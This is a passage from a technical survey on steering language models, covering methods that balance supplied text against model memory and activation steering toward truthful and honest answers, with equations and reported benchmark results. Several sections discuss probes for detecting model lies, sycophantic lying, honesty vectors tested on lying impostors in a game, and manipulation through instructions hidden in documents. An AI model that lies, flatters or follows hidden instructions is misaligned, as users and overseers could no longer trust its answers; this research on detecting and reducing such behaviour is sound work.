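These methods are all built to help a model use a text without losing what it already knows. An operator may instead want to set the balance between memory and text by hand, for instance to favour memory when the documents come from an unreliable source. *Parameters vs. Context* (2025) presents CK-PLUG, which tests each token for a conflict between memory and text and then applies an adjustable balance.

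The conflict test compares the entropy of the two distributions, measured in bits:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

If the text raises the entropy, meaning the model becomes less certain, CK-PLUG treats the token as a conflict. Otherwise, it leaves the prediction made with the text unchanged. In the World Cup example, the entropy rises from 0.75 bits without the text to 1.34 bits with it, so CK-PLUG detects a conflict.

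For these tokens, CK-PLUG separates the prediction into a memory part, $\log p_{\text{without}}$, and a text part, $\log p_{\text{with}} - \log p_{\text{without}}$. A balance $\rho$ between 0 and 1 (the paper's $\alpha$) sets their weights:

$$s = \rho \log p_{\text{without}} + (1-\rho)\,[\log p_{\text{with}} - \log p_{\text{without}}]$$

Collecting terms gives

$$s = (1-\rho)\log p_{\text{with}} + (2\rho - 1)\log p_{\text{without}}$$

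When $\rho$ is below ½, the second coefficient is negative, which means that the method subtracts the memory prediction. For $\rho$ between 0 and ½, taking out a factor of $\rho$ makes the connection explicit:

$$s = \rho\left[(1+\lambda)\log p_{\text{with}} - \lambda \log p_{\text{without}}\right], \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-2\rho}{\rho}$$

The expression in brackets is context-aware decoding. Multiplying every score by $\rho$ before the softmax is equivalent to setting the temperature to $1/\rho$, so in this range CK-PLUG is context-aware decoding at a higher temperature, apart from the conflict test and a restriction to tokens that rank highly in either part. The two strengths that Shi and colleagues used, 0.5 and 1, correspond to $\rho = 0.4$ and $\rho = 1/3$.

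The rest of the range follows from the same equation:

| Balance ρ | What the score does |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Ranks tokens only by how much the text raises their probability |
| Between 0 and ½ | Context-aware decoding |
| ½ | Ranks tokens as the ordinary with-text prediction does |
| Between ½ and 1 | Blends the two predictions, with no subtraction |
| 1 | Uses the without-text prediction |

The temperature makes a difference with sampling but not with greedy decoding. With sampling at $\rho = ⅓$, "three" gets 66% of the combined probability of "two" and "three", compared with 87% for context-aware decoding at the equivalent strength.

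The paper measures control by the memory share, which is the percentage of answers matching the model's memory among those that match either its memory or the text. On questions with falsified documents, the memory share of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 ranged from 9.9% at $\rho = 0$ to 71.9% at $\rho = 1$. The results table gives 43.5% for ordinary decoding, but the abstract gives the baseline as 42.1%, which the table lists for $\rho = ½$. According to the derivation, ordinary decoding and $\rho = ½$ should almost coincide, and for Mistral they gave identical results on the same questions.

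The memory share stays well below 100% because CK-PLUG adjusts the balance only where its conflict test detects a conflict. If a false document makes the model more certain, entropy falls, so the test detects no conflict and CK-PLUG keeps the text's answer, even at $\rho = 1$. But removing the test does more harm. At $\rho = 0$, 82.4% of Llama 3's answers contained either the memory answer or the text's answer with the test, compared with 53.8% without it. Many of the remaining answers presumably came from tokens that neither source supported.

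CK-PLUG can also set the balance automatically, from the two entropies:

$$\rho = \frac{H_{\text{with}}}{H_{\text{with}} + H_{\text{without}}}$$

The more certain prediction gets more influence. However, with a threshold of zero, the conflict test passes a token on only when $H_{\text{with}}$ is the larger of the two. The automatic balance is therefore always above ½ and can only move a prediction towards memory. In the World Cup example, the balance is 0.64 and the answer stays "two". Automatic CK-PLUG still improved most scores on six tasks that used passages retrieved from Wikipedia. For instance, Llama 2's accuracy at checking claims rose from 66.2% to 72.6%. Moving towards memory may have helped because retrieved passages are often irrelevant.

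### Control through small models

Context-aware decoding depends on the supplied text having some effect on the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, found that this effect can be too weak to use. They asked two-option questions in which the text contradicted a correct answer the model had given from memory. Models scored points for following the text, with more credit on harder questions. Context-aware decoding raised the score of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 42.6 to 67.7 but lowered that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 38.1 to 37.0.

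They attribute this to large models being harder to steer away from what they have learned. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen2.5 is slightly larger. Wang, Prasad and colleagues had also raised the NQ-Swap score of the Llama 3 base model of the same size from 55.7% to 81.3%. The models in the newer test were instruction-tuned, which may also matter.

CSKS (Continuously Steering Knowledge Sensitivity) applies proxy-tuning with two small models, one fine-tuned to follow supplied texts and the other to answer from memory. The difference between their predictions is added to the large model's predictions. All three models read the same prompt, including the text. The small models don't have to produce the right answer, only to favour one source over the other. Fine-tuning used 7,568 commonsense questions for each model, and the pairs raised the scores to 66.7 for Llama 3 and 89.3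 for Qwen2.5.

A negative $\lambda$ instead makes the model rely more on its memory. At −2, Llama 3's score fell by 15.9 points and Qwen2.5's by 32.8. The score changed smoothly between the extremes of $\lambda$. The method also worked on GPT-3.5, where Wang, Wang and colleagues could adjust only the five listed log-probabilities, which was enough for a choice between two options.

Strong pushes in either direction also lowered accuracy on unrelated questions. On selected MMLU subjects, where the questions come with no conflicting text, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 83.1% at $\lambda = 2$ and to 85.0% at $\lambda = -2$. A single steering vector can also control the choice between text and memory, by changing the model's activations instead of its logits.

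### Control without judgment

CK-PLUG and CSKS let an operator decide how much a model relies on each source, but neither determines which source is right. In *MCAD-EUC*, Ou, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise existing methods for typically assuming in advance that either the text or the memory is correct. In *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*, Kim, Kim and colleagues write that methods that amplify the text can produce truthful answers from relevant passages but are vulnerable to noisy ones.

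The methods that adjust themselves rely on confidence or disagreement instead of a direct check of which source is correct. This works if the source that produces the more confident prediction is usually the right one. That assumption is doubtful in two cases.

The World Cup question is a case of confident false memory. The model is sure of an outdated answer, and the true text only partly changes its prediction. For the opposite case, suppose a well-written but false document names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Without it, the model gives Canberra 0.80 and Sydney 0.15. With it, Canberra falls to 0.03 and Sydney rises to 0.95. Applying each method's rule to these numbers, with greedy decoding, gives the following answers:

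| Method | True text, false memory | False text, true memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context-aware, λ = 1 | Three (right) | Sydney (wrong) |
| AdaCAD | Two (wrong) | Sydney (wrong) |
| Confidence- and Context-Aware, as described | Two (wrong) | Sydney (wrong) |
| No-Worse | Two (wrong) | Sydney (wrong) |
| CK-PLUG, automatic | Two (wrong) | Sydney (wrong) |

Context-aware decoding gets one of the two cases right, but only because it always shifts the prediction towards the text. The other four methods follow the more confident prediction, which is wrong in both cases. In the second case, the false document lowers the entropy from 0.88 to 0.33 bits, so CK-PLUG doesn't detect a conflict.

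These numbers are invented to make a difficult case, but they illustrate a limit that better thresholds can't remove. Suppose Argentina had won only twice and the text about a third win were a forgery. The model could still produce the same two distributions. Any rule based only on those distributions would then give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them. Telling the cases apart requires other information, such as who published the document and when.

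The model's response to the text can supply some of that information, because an absurd claim may move its prediction less than a plausible one. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, measured this in several models without steering them. They first established what each model believed, then gave it passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model believes that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction attributes them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party.

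When told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. The plausible passages came from collections of questions with more than one defensible answer, so this experiment measures persuasion rather than acceptance of falsehoods. Sun and colleagues also cite earlier work on the opposite failure, in which stronger models were more confident in their own wrong memories than in the supplied text.

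### The best balance depends on the task

Sun and colleagues gave models different tasks based on the same facts. When models had to copy a sentence from the passage, a contradiction between the passage and their memory made little difference. When they had to answer from the passage alone, contradictions lowered every model's score, and GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its memory. Relying more on the text would help in that task, but relying more on memory would help in the task where models had to ignore the passage, so no single value of $\lambda$ or $\rho$ suits both.

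Adding an explanation of the contradiction to a passage improved answers that were supposed to come from the passage and worsened those that were supposed to come from memory.

A language model that grades another model's answers has to follow the answer key, even where the key conflicts with its own knowledge. In one example, the supplied passage recommended treating toothache with sandpaper and motor oil. A model repeated this advice, as the task required, and GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. In a check of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less closely than the humans agreed with each other. Making the grader rely more on the supplied text might correct such errors, but Sun and colleagues warn that blindly following a text also makes a model easier to manipulate through instructions hidden in it.

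When two retrieved passages disagree, a good reply gives both answers and explains the disagreement. Adjusting the balance between memory and text has no setting for this, because it only changes which token the model is likelier to write next. The model can still describe both views over several sentences, but strongly favoring one source at every token makes this harder.

The same setting can have different effects even within one task, because how much a model relies on its memory to begin with depends on the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models with prompts that stated a false capital and then asked for the real one. Rewording only the question changed the share of answers a model gave from memory by up to 95 percentage points in their detailed results, though the abstract gives 80. This largest difference was in Qwen3-14B, between a plain question and a sentence beginning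 "Of course, the capital of". Irrelevant text also changed the answers. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, inserting about 128 tokens on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. In some other model families, the same text made such answers less common.

A value of $\lambda$ or $\rho$ tuned on one prompt format may not carry over to another. Lee and colleagues used the same pair of strengths for all six of their models, and every model's average score improved, so some settings do transfer between models when the prompt format stays the same. With their method, models follow false passages as readily as true ones, and they advise checking documents retrieved from uncontrolled sources before decoding begins.

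## Activation steering toward true answers

Activation steering changes a model's internal vectors, which proxy-tuning, DoLa and context-aware decoding leave unchanged. Steering toward true answers requires a direction that separates true answers from false ones, and a rule for how far to move the vectors along it.

### Building a steering vector

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced Activation Addition, the simplest method, which needs only two prompts. It runs the model on two opposite prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, and takes the difference between their activations at one layer. It then adds that difference to the residual stream while the model processes a new prompt.

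A single pair also differs in ways that have nothing to do with the intended contrast. Contrastive Activation Addition, from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), therefore averages over hundreds of pairs, so that incidental differences tend to cancel. It adds the result at every position after the prompt, whereas Activation Addition adds its vector at the start of the text. With $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ for the activations on the two halves of pair $i$, the steering vector and its use are

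$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i^+ - a_i^-), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda s$$

The other common source of a direction is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector $x$ and turns it into a probability:

$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta \cdot x}}$$

The weights $\theta$ are themselves a vector, and adding a multiple of $\theta$ to $x$ raises the probe's estimate that the answer is true.

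The difference between the average true and false activations usually points in a different direction from the weights of the best linear classifier. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, which average $(3, 1)$ for true answers and $(1, 0)$ for false ones. The difference of averages is $(2, 1)$. Suppose also that the two numbers vary independently around these averages along bell curves, with variances of 4 and 1. The best linear classifier divides each difference by its variance, so its weights are proportional to $(0.5, 1)$, with more weight on the second number because it is less noisy. But only adding the difference of averages moves the average false activation exactly onto the average true one.

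### Inference-Time Intervention

Li and colleagues applied this idea to individual attention heads. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 1,024 of them, 32 in each of its 32 layers. The method, Inference-Time Intervention, works as follows:

1. Pair each TruthfulQA question with each of its reference answers. This gives 5,918 pairs, each labelled true or false.
2. Record every head's output at the last token of each pair, and train one probe per head on four-fifths of the data.
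3. Test the probes on the remaining fifth. Many did no better than chance, but the best, for the 18th head in the 14th layer, was 83.3% accurate.
4. Keep the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in the main setting.
5. For each of these heads, find a truthful direction $\theta_h$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_h$ of the head's outputs along it.
6. While the model writes, shift each chosen head's output by $\lambda$ standard deviations along its direction, at every token.

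The layer's attention step then becomes

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_h Q_h\,(o_h + \lambda\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h)$$

where $o_h$ is the head's normal output, $Q_h$ is the matrix that writes it into the residual stream, and $\theta_h$ is zero for heads outside the chosen set. The standard deviation puts the heads on a common scale. At $\lambda = 15$, a head whose outputs vary by 0.2 along its direction moves by 3, and one whose outputs vary by 0.02 moves by 0.3.

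Li and colleagues used the probes to choose the heads, but the probe weights made poor steering directions. They compared several directions on LLaMA-7B, each at its own best strength. The product of the truth and informativeness rates was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe weights and 42.3% with the difference of averages. The random direction's result shows that merely disturbing these heads does not produce the gain. Shifting all the heads instead of the selected ones gave only 35.4%.

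Steering moved the model away from its original behaviour on ordinary web text. For the difference of averages, the KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after steering was 0.27. Cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the token that actually came next, rose from 2.16 to 2.41, so perplexity rose from 8.7 to 11.1.

Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, gained the most, rising from 32.5% to 65.1%. The results table shows that this figure is again the product of the true and informative shares, although the abstract calls it truthfulness. The share of true answers rose from 32.7% to 66.6%, so almost all the answers stayed informative. Vicuna, another instruction-tuned version, went from 55.6% to 88.6% true, but its product rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%, which implies that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Vicuna also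 drifted furthest, with a KL divergence of 1.41.

Prompting outperformed steering when each method could use only 5% of the TruthfulQA questions. LLaMA-7B scored 49.5% with solved examples in its prompt, 43.5% with steering, and 51.4% with both.

### The argument from hidden knowledge

Li and colleagues designed the method to close a gap between "knowing" and "telling". They report that probes on LLaMA-7B's activations were about 40 percentage points more accurate at classifying answers as true or false than the model was at writing true ones. If the activations contain information about truth that does not reach the output, and moving them along the truthful direction makes the answers truer, then steering seems to draw on knowledge the model already had.

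However, the gap is between scores on two different tasks. The probe judges answers that people have already written, and it would be right about 56% of the time by always choosing "false", because each question has an average of 4.1 false answers and 3.2 true ones. The model has to produce its own answer, which can be harder, just as a student may recognise the right name in a list without being able to recall it. Gekhman and colleagues' test of hidden knowledge is fairer in this respect, because it ranks the same answers by output probabilities and by activations.

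Some of the probe's 83.3% accuracy may come from wording. Namjoo and colleagues found that surface features such as negation often reveal which TruthfulQA answers are true, and activations encode those features too.

Tests on more controlled statements show that a probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the probes were nearly perfect on plain sentences but ranked almost every false negated sentence above the true ones. This is what we would expect if those layers represent whether a city and a country belong together but do not yet account for the "not". Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds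 of sentence. For arithmetic, a usable truth direction appeared only in later layers.

Lying is a harder test for truth probes than negation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) scored probes by how often they rank a random true example above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional, worked well on the others. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer for a supposed expert's preferred one. They also failed when the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement broke the instructions. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so a general direction exists, but training on simple facts doesn't find it.

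Other tests of transfer have had mixed results. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements carried over to logical variations and short question answering, while *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally fail on new tasks. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a probe trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly in chat settings. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that truth probes did not consistently rank the model's actual lies in a game used to study deception.

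Even when a direction transfers, there is some doubt about what it represents. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* notes that its probes probably capture a mixture of objective fact and widely accepted belief. The two coincide for most facts but conflict on most TruthfulQA questions. A direction learned from plain facts could therefore favour a popular misconception, and one learned from TruthfulQA could favour contradicting popular beliefs, even correct ones.

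Li and colleagues applied their TruthfulQA directions to three other sets of questions without retuning. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. In the first two tests, the model only had to give the right answer a higher probability than one plausible false answer written by GPT-4. Guessing would score 50%, so the steered model was still close to chance on Natural Questions. The results suggest that the directions don't lower accuracy on other questions and may raise it slightly, but they don't show that the model would get more facts right in its own writing.

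As Li and colleagues increased the steering strength $\lambda$, the model answered "I have no comment" more often, and the product of truth and informativeness first rose and then fell. Some of the effect at high strength is therefore caution. Caution doesn't explain the whole effect, because Alpaca's answers became truer while remaining informative. Alpaca may have recalled more facts or become more likely to contradict a question's premise, and either change would raise its TruthfulQA score.

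How well a direction detects truth also doesn't always predict how steering along it changes a model's answers. Ying and colleagues found that steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the model's confidence in correct answers, but steering along the general direction made performance slightly worse. The model may represent truth along the general direction without using it to choose answers. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite case, in which a direction affected the model's output even though the corresponding probe failed the tests of accuracy and transfer.

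### Pushing only as far as needed

Inference-Time Intervention adds the same shift whether an activation already looks truthful or not. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, use the probe to set the size of the shift as well:

$$\lambda\,(1 - p + \beta)\,\theta$$

Here $p$ is the probe's estimated probability that the activation is truthful, and $\beta$ is a small adjustable constant. If $\beta$ is zero, an activation with $p = 0.9$ gets a tenth of the full push and one with $p = 0.2$ gets eight-tenths. The method also groups training questions whose true and false answers differ in similar ways, and gives each group its own probes and vectors.

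In their tests on LLaMA-7B, the original method raised the combined score from 23.1% to 29.9%, a smaller gain than Li and colleagues reported. The adaptive version raised it to 42.3%. It also raised the share of true answers from 24.0% to 58.0%, but if the combined score is the product of the true and informative shares, the share of informative answers fell from about 96% to 73%. On the chat version of Llama 2, truth and informativeness both improved.

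**Optimal control.** A push at one layer also changes the input to every later layer. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, account for this with the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool from control engineering. They treat the layers as successive time steps and look for a series of pushes that keeps the activations near a target while keeping the pushes small.

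At each layer $k$, they compute the difference of averages and split it into a direction $v_k$ of length one and a size $\mu_k$. The inner product $v_k \cdot z_k$ measures how strongly the current activation $z_k$ expresses the desired property, and the target is $\lambda\mu_k$. The push is

$$u_k = (\lambda\mu_k - v_k \cdot z_k)\,K_k v_k$$

If the target is 6, the bracketed term is 2 when the activation measures 4 and −1 when it measures 7, in which case the method pushes the activation back toward the target. The matrix $K_k$ adjusts the push for its effect on later layers. Finding it requires treating each layer as approximately linear. Skifstad and colleagues found that these linear approximations were similar enough across inputs to compute the matrices once and reuse them for every token.

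The table gives the product of truth and informativeness on TruthfulQA, followed by accuracy on MMLU, both in per cent. "Simple feedback" uses the same targets with a basic controller that does not plan for later layers.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 48.6 / 51.9 | 46.2 / 64.7 | 53.2 / 78.8 | 55.3 / 82.8 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 47.5 / 54.0 | 53.2 / 67.2 | 57.0 / 79.0 | 53.2 / 83.0 |
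| Activation Addition | 59.0 / 35.3 | 59.1 / 46.6 | 55.9 / 61.0 | not given |
| Simple feedback | 58.3 / 50.8 | 63.0 / 64.4 | 61.5 / 75.9 | 78.5 / 79.2 |
| Optimal control | 67.8 / 48.8 | 63.6 / 65.0 | 76.3 / 71.7 | 84.7 / 75.4 |

Inference-Time Intervention helped two of the models and slightly hurt the other two. Activation Addition raised the share of Gemma's answers that were true from 50.6% to 67.9%, but it lowered informativeness by nine points and MMLU accuracy by almost 17. Optimal control had the highest score on every model, and at least 92% of its answers stayed informative, so refusals can't explain the gains. On Llama, though, simple feedback did almost as well, which suggests that most of the improvement there came from measuring and correcting the activation and that planning ahead added little.

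Optimal control also lowered both Qwen models' MMLU scores by about seven points, which suggests that steering does more than release stored knowledge. Skifstad and colleagues tuned every method for its main score and for varied output but not for MMLU, so the MMLU column is the better guide to side effects. Their table also repeats the same TruthfulQA figures for Gemma and Llama under two further methods, apparently because of a copying error, but this does not affect the rows above.

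### Steering toward honesty

Honesty differs from truthfulness because a model that avoids saying things it "believes" to be false can still be wrong. Honesty may be easier to achieve through steering, since steering only has to stop the model from misreporting information it already has.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) built an honesty vector from 50 invented scenarios. In each scenario, the prompt states that the model made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user then asks about it. Each prompt has two versions, which differ only in whether the final instruction is to report truthfully or to deflect. They trained a probe on activations averaged over the model's own honest and dishonest replies, and used the probe's weights as the honesty vector. In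 this case, the weights pointed in almost the same direction as the difference between the average honest and dishonest activations.

They compared a fixed push with two methods that act only on tokens on the dishonest side of the probe's boundary. One moves such a token to a set target. The other reflects it across the boundary, which barely changes tokens that were already close to it. If the boundary is at 0 and the target is at 3, the first method moves a token at −2 to 3, and the second moves it to 2. A token at −0.1 moves to 3 under the first method but only to 0.1 under the second. Neither method moves a token at 1.

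On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 53.6% for honesty without steering, 81.2% with the target method and 75.5% with reflection. The same vector worked in settings unlike the training scenarios. In the social deduction game *Among Us*, steering only the impostors, who win by lying, raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and 80% with reflection. When Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, its MASK score dropped to 46.2%, and the vector from the original model raised it to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with reflection.

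The fixed push lowered scores on all three tests of general ability. Reflection preserved ability best. The target method did worse on Llama because many tokens in ordinary text fell on the dishonest side of the boundary and received an unnecessary push.

Herbster and colleagues did not test sycophancy, and Ying and colleagues' results suggest that one honesty vector may not cover it. In the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on factual and similar truths scored 0.74 at detecting sycophantic lies, but in the chat version they scored only 0.62. Further training seems to have made the model's representation of sycophantic lies less similar to its representation of other kinds of dishonesty.

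### Why steering vectors sometimes work in reverse

An average improvement can hide individual cases that get worse. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this for 36 behaviours, mostly personality traits, in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Each question had two possible answers, one matching the behaviour and one not. The effect of Contrastive Activation Addition on a question is the change in the gap between the two logits:

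$$\Delta m = (z^+ - z^-)_{\text{steered}} - (z^+ - z^-)_{\text{original}}$$

If steering lowers the intended answer's logit from 2.0 to 1.8 and raises the other answer's from 1.5 to 1.6, the gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2. Steering has then pushed the model away from the intended answer, and Braun calls such a question anti-steerable.

Behaviours had fewer anti-steerable questions when the activation differences from the training pairs pointed in similar directions. Suppose two pairs give the differences $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$. Each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with their average, $(2, 0)$. If the differences are instead $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$, the similarity with their average, $(1, 0)$, is only 0.32, so the steering vector represents neither pair well. Steering was also more reliable when the two sets of activations overlapped less along the vector. Braun concludes that steering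 is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Changing the style of the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six newer models and 38 datasets, including five on truthfulness. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the difference of averages divided by the total variance within the two classes:

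$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|s\|^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

In the earlier example with two numbers, the squared length is 5 and each class has a total variance of 5, so the ratio is 0.5. Across models and datasets, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the answers responded to steering. In artificial data where Bhattarai and Alhanai knew the true direction, a high ratio was associated with a vector that had recovered it. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions. Both studies predict which behaviours are easy to steer, but neither predicts which individual questions steering will push the wrong way.

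Steering can fail even where a probe separates the classes clearly. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a probe that was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, yet steering the early layers had no effect on the target token's probability. A better predictor of steering's effect was how often the right token already ranked first when Billa applied the model's output step to an intermediate layer, as DoLa does. Across 24 simple concepts and five models, this measure's highest value in any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect.

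Steering at a layer chosen by this measure works toward false answers as well as true ones. When steered with a vector for "Paris" at layer 22, Gemma completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering toward Paris had no effect at layer 13, the middle layer, which researchers often choose by default.

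## How activation steering and output steering relate

A steering vector's effect depends on where in the model it is applied. The latest possible place is just before the model turns its final activation into logits, where activation steering and output steering are the same operation.

### Steering the final activation

Let the token vectors $u_v$ be the rows of a matrix $W$, so that the logits are $z = Wh$. Adding a steering vector $s$ to the final activation $h$ gives

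$$z_{\text{new}} = W(h + \lambda s) = Wh + \lambda Ws$$

The entry of $Ws$ for token $v$ is $u_v \cdot s$. After the softmax, the new probabilities are

$$p_{\text{new}}(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p(v)\, e^{\lambda\,(u_v \cdot s)}$$

This is the general formula for output steering with $e^{u_v \cdot s}$ in place of the ratio $p^+/p^-$. Since $W$ and $s$ never change, each token gets the same multiplier at every step, whatever the text. The vector therefore acts as a fixed logit bias, like the one Cohen and colleagues learned from correct answers.

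In the two-dimensional example about Australia's capital, $h$ is $(2, 1)$. With $s = (0, -1)$, the probabilities change as follows:

| Token | Bias per unit of λ | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sydney | −1 | 70.5% | 55% | 33% | 4% |
| Canberra | 0 | 26% | 33% | 33% | 11% |
| Melbourne | +2 | 3.5% | 12% | 33% | 84% |

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a steering vector at the last layer as direct token substitution, which makes an answer open with words such as "Step" or "In order to".

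The algebra also works in reverse. Context-aware decoding combines logits from two runs of one model, so

$$z_{\text{with}} + \lambda\,(z_{\text{with}} - z_{\text{without}}) = W\,[\,h_{\text{with}} + \lambda\,(h_{\text{with}} - h_{\text{without}})\,]$$

Context-aware decoding steers the final activation with a vector that it recomputes at every token. DoLa's contrast between layers has the same form. Proxy-tuning does not, because the small models have their own output matrices, so the difference between their logits need not equal the output matrix $W$ times any vector. If the steering vector $s$ is instead a difference of average final activations over many example pairs, $Ws$ is the average difference between the logits of the two examples in each pair, and steering with $s$ reuses that average for every new text.

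Most models normalise the final activation by rescaling it before multiplying it by $W$. The equations above are exact if $h$ is the activation after rescaling. If the steering vector is added before that step, increasing $\lambda$ also changes how much the model rescales the sum. This affects the original logits as a change of temperature would, and it makes the bias depend on the text, because different texts give activations of different lengths.

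Suppose the model in the example rescales every final activation to a length of $\sqrt5$, which $(2, 1)$ already has. At $\lambda = 10$, Melbourne's logit would be 18 above Canberra's without rescaling, but it is 4.4 above with rescaling. With rescaling, the gap can't exceed 4.5, however large $\lambda$ becomes.

A fixed bias can also be applied selectively. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* scores each token by how much more often it appears in texts of a wanted kind, such as elementary reading material. At each step, the method adds a constant to the logits of the highest-scoring tokens among those the model rates most likely. The best constant for reading level was 1.5, which multiplies a token's odds against a token without the bonus by 4.5. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rewrote texts to one of three reading levels, GPT-4o judged 84.5% of them to be at the requested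 level, compared with 37.1% for prompting. A vector added to the final activation isn't restricted to likely tokens, so it can also promote implausible ones.

### Steering an earlier layer

Let $F$ stand for all the computation from a middle layer to the logits, and $x$ for the activation at that layer. For a small push,

$$F(x + \lambda s) \approx F(x) + \lambda\, J(x)\, s$$

The Jacobian $J(x)$ is a table of how fast each logit changes with each number in $x$. For the final activation, the Jacobian is $W$. At earlier layers, it depends on $x$ and therefore on the text so far, so the same vector produces different token biases for different texts. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise notes that a fixed vector's effect depends on the activation it is added to and on the computation that follows.

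Suppose a later layer takes one number from the activation and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Canberra's logit rises by 3 for each unit of this output, and steering adds $\lambda$ to the number. If the number is 1 for one text, steering raises the logit by $3\lambda$. If it is −2 for another text, the logit doesn't change until $\lambda$ passes 2. At $\lambda = 3$, the logit has risen by 3, but the approximation predicted no change because the slope at $\lambda = 0$ was zero.

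Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found a case of this dependence in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. When a single sentence contradicted the model's memory, switching off one attention head raised the probability of the sentence's answer by 13 points. Switching off the same head lowered the probability of the context's answer by 17 points when the context was a coherent paragraph making the same kind of false claim.

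The approximation gets worse as the push grows. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) derived a limit on the error while using a steering vector to shorten models' written reasoning. If $s$ has length one and the slopes change by at most $L$ for each unit moved along it, the error in the logits is at most $\tfrac12 L\lambda^2$. The predicted change grows only in proportion to $\lambda$, so the limit becomes a larger share of it as $\lambda$ increases. For example, if the predicted change is $2\lambda$ and $L$ is 1, the error is at most 2.5% of the predicted change at $\lambda = 0.1$, but could be as large as the predicted change at $\lambda = 4$.

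### Changes that no steering vector can make

The logits equal $W$ times the final activation, whichever layer the steering vector is added to. If activations have 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the possible logit vectors span at most 4,096 of the 100,000 dimensions. Activation steering therefore cannot produce most combinations of changes to individual tokens' logits.

In the three-city example, Canberra's token vector, $(1, 0)$, equals two-thirds of Sydney's plus one-third of Melbourne's. Its logit is therefore always the same weighted average of theirs and can never be higher than both. No change to the activations can make "Canberra" the single most likely token, but raising its logit directly by 1.5 gave it a probability of 61%. With thousands of dimensions, a token is much less likely to be limited in this way, but the general restriction still applies.

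Output steering has no corresponding limit if it can run a second, activation-steered copy of the model. Using the steered copy as the favoured source and the original as the disfavoured one, with $\lambda = 1$, gives exactly the steered copy's distribution. In practice, the two methods differ in the computation and model access they need. Activation steering can use one vector to produce a different bias for every text in a single run, while output steering has to get those biases from another source.

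### What remains after a token is chosen

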